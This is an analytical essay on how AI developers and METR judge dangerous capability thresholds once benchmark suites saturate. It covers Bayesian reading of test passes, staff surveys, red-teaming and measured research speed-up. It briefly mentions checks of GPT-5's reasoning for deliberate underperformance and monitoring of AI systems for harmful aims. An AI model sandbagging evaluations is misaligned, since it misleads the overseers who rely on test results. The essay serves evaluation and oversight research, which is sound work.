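The claim about the threshold is much harder to support because it requires the reverse of the necessity premise, that the test task demands at least as much ability as the dangerous activity. Precursor tasks are designed to be easier than that activity, so passing even the hardest one usually doesn't show that a model has the ability the activity requires. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) quotes a passage in which Anthropic described consistent success on a set of hacking challenges as "likely a minimum requirement" for giving meaningful help with cyber operations. A model can meet that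 requirement and still lack other abilities needed for an attack.

Stein-Perlman criticises developers for the opposite mistake, reporting strong scores and then calling the model safe without explaining why. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests and nearly saturated the fourth, yet OpenAI judged it still short of the threshold. Stein-Perlman wrote that the results seemed to suggest dangerous abilities and certainly didn't rule them out. He is right about the second point, but whether the results suggest dangerous abilities depends on how much of the real work the tests covered.

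A developer can sometimes avoid this problem by measuring what the threshold describes. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded after METR's study of Anthropic that the company seemed to have crossed this threshold already. But METR's range for the speed-up includes values both below and above the threshold. Even if the speed-up is exactly twofold, METR tentatively attributed only 80% of the increase to AI, which gives a factor of about 1.8, just short of the threshold. METR also warned, according to Infobae, that its index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement.

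How dangerous a model is in use depends on conditions in the world as well as on the model. GPT-6 Astra completed AISI's Zero Energy range on every attempt, but nobody was monitoring the alerts. In biology, o3 scored highly on troubleshooting, but this did not translate into a clear benefit for novices in the laboratory. A model that hasn't reached the threshold can also be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system below human level could enable new attacks by automating them on a large scale.

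### How much a pass should change the estimate

Bayes' rule shows how far a test result should move a probability:

P(dangerous | pass) = P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(pass)

This example uses invented numbers. "Dangerous" means at or above the threshold, and "harmless" means below it. Before the test, evaluators think a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous and that a dangerous model would pass either suite 98% of the time. The table applies these figures to 1,000 models, 200 of them dangerous, for two suites that differ only in how many harmless models pass.

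| | 90% of harmless models pass | 30% of harmless models pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous models that pass | 196 | 196 |
| Harmless models that pass | 720 | 240 |
| **Chance of danger after a pass** | **21%** | **45%** |
| Dangerous models that fail | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless models that fail | 80 | 560 |
| **Chance of danger after a failure** | **5%** | **0.7%** |

On the easier suite, a pass hardly changes the estimated probability that a model is dangerous, because nearly every model passes. A failure still cuts that probability to a quarter of what it was. On the harder suite, a pass more than doubles the probability, but the model is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous. A suite can therefore be good at ruling out a danger even when passing it is poor evidence that the danger exists.

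For a pass to raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 90%, no more than about 2.7% of harmless models could pass. Many dangerous models would probably fail tasks that hard too, so a failure would no longer be reassuring. Evaluators who want to rule dangers both in and out will usually need different tasks for each.

The 98% pass rate for dangerous models in the example combines the necessity and elicitation premises. If poor elicitation lowers that rate to 70%, a model that fails the harder suite has a 10% chance of being dangerous instead of 0.7%.

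Real evaluators can't look these rates up, because nobody has a collection of models known to be dangerous or harmless. The rates also change as models improve. More of the models below the threshold will pass, so a pass becomes weaker evidence of danger. The starting probability of danger should rise too, so a developer may have good reason to worry more about a new model even though its perfect score adds almost no evidence.

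### The case for acting without proof

The best argument for precaution is that when a model passes, the developer loses the evidence that could have justified going without safeguards. This argument doesn't depend on the pass being evidence of danger. In the example, a pass on the easier suite leaves the probability almost where it started, at 21%, while a failure would have reduced it to 5%.

Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *M* the cost of leaving a dangerous model unprotected and *F* the cost of protecting a harmless one. Safeguards are worth applying if

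*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

If *M* is ten times *F*, this holds whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%, so the developer should apply safeguards at 21% but not at 5%. For a mass-casualty threshold, *M* could be far more than ten times *F*, and the argument would hold at much lower probabilities.

The two errors also differ in how easily a developer can correct them. A developer can relax safeguards once harder tests show that they aren't needed, but it can't undo an attack or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. And if developers had to add safeguards only after someone proved a model dangerous, a company could put off the expense by never building harder tests. Barnett and Thiergart add that safeguards designed only for the abilities a model has demonstrated will be too weak if its true abilities are greater.

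### The case against treating saturation as danger

Critics of this position argue that it makes the threshold depend on the test makers' budget. If passing a suite's hardest tasks counts as crossing the threshold, a developer with an old suite crosses it earlier than a competitor with a new one, even if their models are identical. In the example, four out of five declarations that a model had crossed the threshold would be wrong on the easier suite. Regulators and staff might learn to ignore these declarations, and unnecessary safeguards would block legitimate work by virologists and network defenders.

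Past benchmarks give this worry some support. According to Second Thoughts, language models were beating people on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers sometimes optimise models for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over well to real applications. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post defended very high pass marks partly because current tests don't require the long-term memory that useful work needs.

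Much of the disagreement goes away if developers separate the decision to apply safeguards from the claim that a model has reached the threshold. A developer can apply safeguards because it can't rule out the danger, and report that as its reason. The threshold then keeps its meaning, and better tests could still show that the model is below it. The complaint about cost remains, and it is strongest where *M* isn't much larger than *F*, or where tests overstate ability so much that the starting probability should have been low.

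### Tests and real work

Good evidence suggests that tests are cleaner than real work. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences: none of METR's original tasks involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. In a follow-up, their performance dropped substantially when their work was scored holistically rather than with automatic checks.

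*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief news summary, reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, because of poor quality or broken project conventions. If that proportion held generally, a model that passed 80% of such tasks would produce acceptable work on only 40%.

Real performance can vary widely by type of work. From August to October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis, 43% of work on research infrastructure and 25% of work on software that runs and serves models, according to internal figures reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some work that looked finished needed substantial correction.

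Those rates don't measure how much the agents help people, though. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. An agent that often needs correction can still matter a great deal for a threshold about helping people.

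The largest claimed gap comes from Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Benchmark trends imply 80% horizons of roughly nine hours at OpenAI and six hours at Google, but Naam estimates that the real horizons are 33 and 41 times shorter. His OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

Naam accepts that METR's use of people new to a project could alone explain up to a factor of ten in the gaps. Dividing by ten leaves gaps of about 3.3 and 4.1. The benchmark side of the comparison is also an estimate. It relies on the rule of five index points per doubling, so an error in that rule would change the gaps.

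The gap between the two estimates also depends on the success rate used. The rough fit to OpenAI's October figures gave a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Benjamin Todd's benchmark-based estimate of 30 to 40 hours is about 14 to 18 times that. If his estimate also refers to 50% success, the gap is about half as large as at 80%. The comparison is loose because Todd worked from Anthropic's index, while OpenAI's figures describe its own agents. But for thresholds about misuse, the 50% figure is usually more relevant.

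Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends predict. OpenAI's data can't confirm or rule this out, since its researchers may have changed which jobs they delegate. The figures understate the growth if researchers handed over harder jobs as the agents improved, and overstate it if they learned to choose jobs that suit agents.

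Other commentators have drawn opposite conclusions. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had inferred very short timelines from benchmark trends. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose earlier scenario Naam criticises, shortened its forecasts after METR's study of Anthropic. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the group's forecaster Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. That revision isn't a reply to Naam, and it relies on how fast AI is improving, whereas Naam's strongest evidence concerns its present level.

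Naam's case about models' present level of capability is persuasive for thresholds about replacing researchers. A perfect score on clean, self-contained tasks clearly overstates what a model can do in a large company's codebase. The evidence applies less well to hacking, because nobody reviews an attack program for style, and an automatic check that the program worked measures something close to what the attacker wants. The absence of defenders from the tests matters much more for hacking.

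Even with a 33-fold gap, real performance might reach today's benchmark estimates in about two years. The gap amounts to about five doublings, and OpenAI's figures imply a doubling time of five months for 50% success. With Naam's slower growth at 80% success, it would take longer.

### Extrapolating from the previous model

When a test suite can no longer set an upper bound on a model's capability, the developer can try to calculate one from the last model the suite could bound. If *U* is the older model's upper bound and *J* is the largest factor by which the new model could plausibly be more capable, the new bound is *U* × *J*.

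The upper end of METR's January 2026 interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was about 12 hours. Suppose *J* is 2.4, the jump METR measured between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, should then have a horizon of at most about 29 hours (2.4 times 12), which is below the 40-hour threshold used in earlier examples. When METR measured Opus 4.6 directly, the interval was 5 to 66 hours. Extrapolation therefore gave the developer a tighter upper bound than testing did, since the test result could not rule out a horizon above the threshold.

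The method works for only one step here, because extrapolating to another model would raise the bound to 70 hours. Even the first step fails if the jump is more than 3.3-fold, and METR's data on the jump from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 were consistent with a tenfold increase.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 that also considered whether near-future models could pose a catastrophic risk of loss of control. METR added automated checks of GPT-5's reasoning for deliberate underperformance and asked OpenAI for assurances that the test results weren't misleading. These steps make the assessment of GPT-5 more reliable, but they can't limit how much more capable the next model might be.

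Extrapolating from a long trend uses more data, but trends can change. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 then had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5, released only two and a half months earlier. A doubling time of 196 days would have predicted about 7 hours, and one of 89 days about 9.6. Both predictions are within METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6, so it is unclear how much of the surprise was a real jump. The acceleration later in the year was also unexpected, and thezvi reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had given it a probability of about 4%.

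Extrapolating from a measure that doesn't saturate would help. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because OpenAI made most of its progress through later stages of training. Over a shorter period, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, METR's time horizon grew about 61-fold. A developer watching only perplexity would have missed nearly all of that growth. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky also objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

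General capability indexes include the effects of later training, but a small rise in an average can hide a large change in one skill. GPT-6 Astra scored only four points above GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch AI's index, yet it solved Zero Energy in every completed run and Sol never did. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* gives a reason for caution about all such measures: a higher score is evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better, which we would need to know to extrapolate.

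A bound calculated this way is most believable when the new model uses the same training methods as the old one, is released soon after it, and improves by similar amounts on unrelated test suites where scores can still rise. It is least believable after a change in training methods, such as the move to reasoning models.

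## What developers rely on once their suites are saturated

When a suite can no longer set an upper bound on a model's ability, the developer still has to decide which safeguards the model needs. Developers have extrapolated from earlier models, asked their own staff what a model can do, relied on specialists' judgement, and tried to measure whether AI is already speeding up their research. Several times they have applied stronger safeguards without claiming that a model had reached the threshold.

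### The decisions so far

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping people make biological weapons, as a precaution because the model might have been able to give such help. Anthropic didn't require these safeguards for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which it concluded "remained below the thresholds of concern" (quoted in Stein-Perlman, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*).

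By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reportedly saturated most of Anthropic's suites for AI research, biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic still concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, according to METR's (2026) review of the company's argument. That month, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

OpenAI's framework has a higher level, "Critical". In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and in September it declared that the model had.

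Anthropic's later decisions were mostly about AI research. In August it reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than its threshold of a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than before, because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discloses that the company had also revised the threshold since its previous report. According to thezvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on the model's testing and safety, put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more.

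*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic announced that the company had met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". These statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

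### Staff surveys

Anthropic had begun to depend on staff surveys before Opus 4.6. When it assessed Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, its AI research tests were already mostly saturated, so it surveyed employees who used the model. The model would count as below the threshold if most of them thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive.

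Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, objected that this bar was far too lenient. He argued that if even a quarter of the staff thought the model could do a junior researcher's job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could.

Suppose Anthropic surveys 16 employees at random from a relevant group in which 40% believe the model could do the job. The model would clear the first half of the bar if no more than seven answered "yes", which would happen about 72% of the time. If four "yes" answers, a quarter of the sample, were enough to fail the model, it would pass only about 7% of the time.

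For Opus 4.6, the reported result was that 0 of 16 staff said yes, which would have passed either version. The earlier formula for a model that fails every task gives an upper bound of 17% on the share of staff who would have said yes. This bound describes staff opinion, not the model's ability. Colleagues who use the same tools on similar projects could easily all be wrong in the same way, and surveying more of them wouldn't fix that.

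METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". If that answer was among the 0 of 16, the true count was 0 of 15, which raises the bound only to 18%, so the error matters mainly as a sign of how carefully Anthropic handled its main evidence. Ordinary readers could not have caught the error. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the survey questions and details of how Anthropic followed up with participants among the evidence that Anthropic had not made public.

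METR agreed with Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 that the risk was very low, but concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. METR based its agreement on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. It expected Anthropic to revise its public report in response.

METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before being able to fully automate it. That objection looks stronger now, because Anthropic said in November that Mythos 5.2 had met the company's threshold because of the speed-up, even though the model didn't seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers.

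Employees also have reasons to give biased answers. Saying "yes" could bring costly safeguards or delay a product they helped build. But people who work on a model may be inclined to think highly of it, and in late 2026 their company was preparing what KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes as possibly the biggest initial public offering ever. Nobody has measured either effect. Greenblatt recommended that Anthropic publish the exact questions and survey only people who had used the model for more than a week or two.

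In a survey described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model in October 2026 estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because respondents had put little effort into them.

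Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. Taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would be equally happy keeping its AI tools or losing them all and having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely.

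People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in value. In a survey of AI use by METR (2026), participants said AI made them a median of 3 times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even the lower figures.

A 12-fold gain for individuals wouldn't contradict a much smaller one for the company. Suppose 55% of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest, such as waiting for training runs, goes no faster. The whole job then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half. Productivity polls would be more useful if they also included a question about how much of the work had not sped up.

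### Expert judgement and red-teaming

Specialists can examine a model without a fixed set of tasks. In red-teaming, they try to get dangerous help from it. They can follow up on a surprising answer, and may notice a mistake that would ruin an otherwise impressive plan. They are an obvious replacement for a saturated suite because they can keep asking new questions.

Readers of a developer's report often can't tell what the specialists found. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities because it did "not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". The company mentioned open-ended red-teaming, but as Stein-Perlman points out, it shared results only from six multiple-choice tests. It gave no human scores for comparison and didn't explain what would have changed its conclusion.

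For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had to consider a higher biological threshold, which concerns help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. In Greenblatt's reading, the company relied mostly on a written uplift trial, in which the model came extremely close to the relevant limit. He thought the model was probably below the threshold, but wanted outsiders to review both the tests and the overall judgement.

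Outside review would help with bias, but it wouldn't make experts good at predicting what a model enables. Virologists greatly overestimated how many novices with AI models would succeed in the 2025 laboratory trial. They erred on the side of caution, but experts could just as easily underestimate an ability they have never seen in a person or a machine.

### Comparison with the previous model

Another common argument is that a new model is only a little better than one already judged to be below the threshold. This argument holds only if the old model really was below the threshold and the improvement is small.

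Greenblatt agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the company's thresholds, but said he would have been much less sure from the system card alone. He relied on METR's time horizons and on the assumption that the model wasn't a big step up in scale from its predecessors. Someone who replied to his comment questioned that assumption, because Opus 4.5 might have had far more reinforcement learning than Opus 4 or 4.1. Outsiders couldn't settle this because it depended on how Anthropic had trained the model.

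Anthropic's reports on the Claude 4 models show how the first condition can fail. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but it hadn't ruled out that Opus 4 was dangerous, so the comparison couldn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe. In cybersecurity, comparison with an earlier model suggested danger. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had already passed. Stein-Perlman found it very unclear how Anthropic got from these results to its conclusion that the model wasn't dangerous.

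A developer can also lose track of which old results still count. When it reported on Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic declared its version of the LAB-Bench biology test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In the Claude 4 report, Anthropic said only that the new models were below the threshold on that test, without mentioning the earlier verdict.

The size of the improvement also depends on elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7, a gain of 0.03. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6, which differs from Anthropic's score for the same model by ten times that gain. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman accepted that there might be a good reason for the discrepancy but wanted the company to explain it.

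If a developer's testing methods leave both models performing far below their real abilities, a small difference in scores is weak evidence of how much those abilities differ. The comparison is much more convincing when the testers have shown that they can get at least the older model to perform at its best.

### Measuring the speed-up itself

For AI research, a developer can check whether the feared acceleration is already happening as well as predict it. Anthropic compares its pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. A doubling in pace meets the threshold only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to bring still more acceleration if it continues.

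Under that wording, as Zinner describes it, AI doesn't have to account for the whole doubling. So METR's tentative estimate that 80% of the acceleration came from AI would not keep Anthropic below the threshold, even though AI's share alone is slightly less than a factor of two.

Estimates of the speed-up rose over the autumn of 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) is the source for the details of the August report's private version.

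| Source of the estimate | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | Less than 2 |
| The same report, private version | Slightly below 2, but plausibly above |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR, 5 November, from benchmark scores | 1.9 (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
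| METR, 5 November, overall judgement | About 2 (range 1.3 to 3) |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. METR's benchmark estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anyone who followed only the public models would have seen much less evidence of a change.

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the investigation for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen staff and took no payment. The benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR calculated it, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies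 do.

So the public evidence is compatible with a modest acceleration. METR's conclusion that the acceleration was about twofold also drew on internal data that Anthropic redacted. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which findings depended on them. It cautions that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled how large the acceleration was.

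Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since faster competitors would add to the danger METR was investigating, but it would justify withholding the methods more easily than the size of the effect.

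The August report shows why outside access matters. The public version put the speed-up below a factor of two, but in the private version Anthropic wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The nonprofit METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. The two organisations therefore disagreed less about whether the models had crossed the threshold than about how close Anthropic had let readers think they were.

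### Finding out early enough

A trend in benchmark scores shows an acceleration only after the research behind it has produced better models. Anthropic warned in a share filing on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In its 2 November filing, it added that this had happened to it before.

Partly for this reason, it makes sense that Anthropic's threshold covers expected doublings as well as observed ones. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had to leave forecasts for future models out of its public report.

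Anthropic also tracks how much of its research is done by AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

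This index could give earlier warning than benchmark scores, because it registers changes in how people work before the resulting models exist. It is also still far from its maximum. But nobody has established how much a given share speeds up research. Claude could lead a quarter of the work with little effect if those tasks weren't holding the research up. Anthropic also acknowledges that methods for such measurements aren't standardised and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

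Direct measurement suits AI research because the outcome builds up gradually inside a company that keeps records. It doesn't work for biology or cybersecurity, where it would mean counting attacks.

### Whether a result could count against release

The four substitutes compare as follows:

| Substitute | Does it warn early? | Can outsiders check it? | Could a result count against release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
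| Staff survey | Yes, if staff use the model for long enough before release | Hardly, while the questions and answers stay private | Yes, if the developer sets a bar, but Anthropic's for Opus 4.5 was lenient |
| Experts and red-teaming | Yes, if they get access before release | Only if the developer publishes the findings or invites outside reviewers | Seldom, because developers rarely state what finding would be too dangerous |
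| Previous model | Before release, but not if a new training method causes a jump | Partly, by testing both models once they are public | Only if the developer fixes a maximum step in advance |
| Measured speed-up | Late from benchmark scores, possibly earlier from staff's use of AI | Only with deep access, and the developer may redact the evidence | It can trigger safeguards, but doesn't require a halt |

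The last column is the weakest part of current practice. Anthropic's earlier policy was to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless the company could be certain the model would be safe. It replaced this with more flexible responses in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive explained that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead.

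Now that Anthropic has met its AI research threshold, its policy calls for other measures. The company plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to watch both staff and AI systems for signs of a threat, test models more systematically for harmful aims, and report on its progress. None of the measures Zinner lists would hold back a model. The policy also recommends stricter steps for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

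Outside reviewers can't block a release either, and they might not control their own reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR expects different terms in future.

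Developers could fix part of this with little effort by stating, before they test a model, which result would change their decision. Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that they seldom do. Greenblatt suggested that where Anthropic has no such standard, as in cybersecurity, it should set one or admit that it no longer judges whether its models are below the threshold and only guesses that they are. He also thought the company should build AI research tasks that take a person a week or two. These would be slow and expensive to make, but a model could fail them, which would again give the developer some evidence of an upper limit on the model's abilities.
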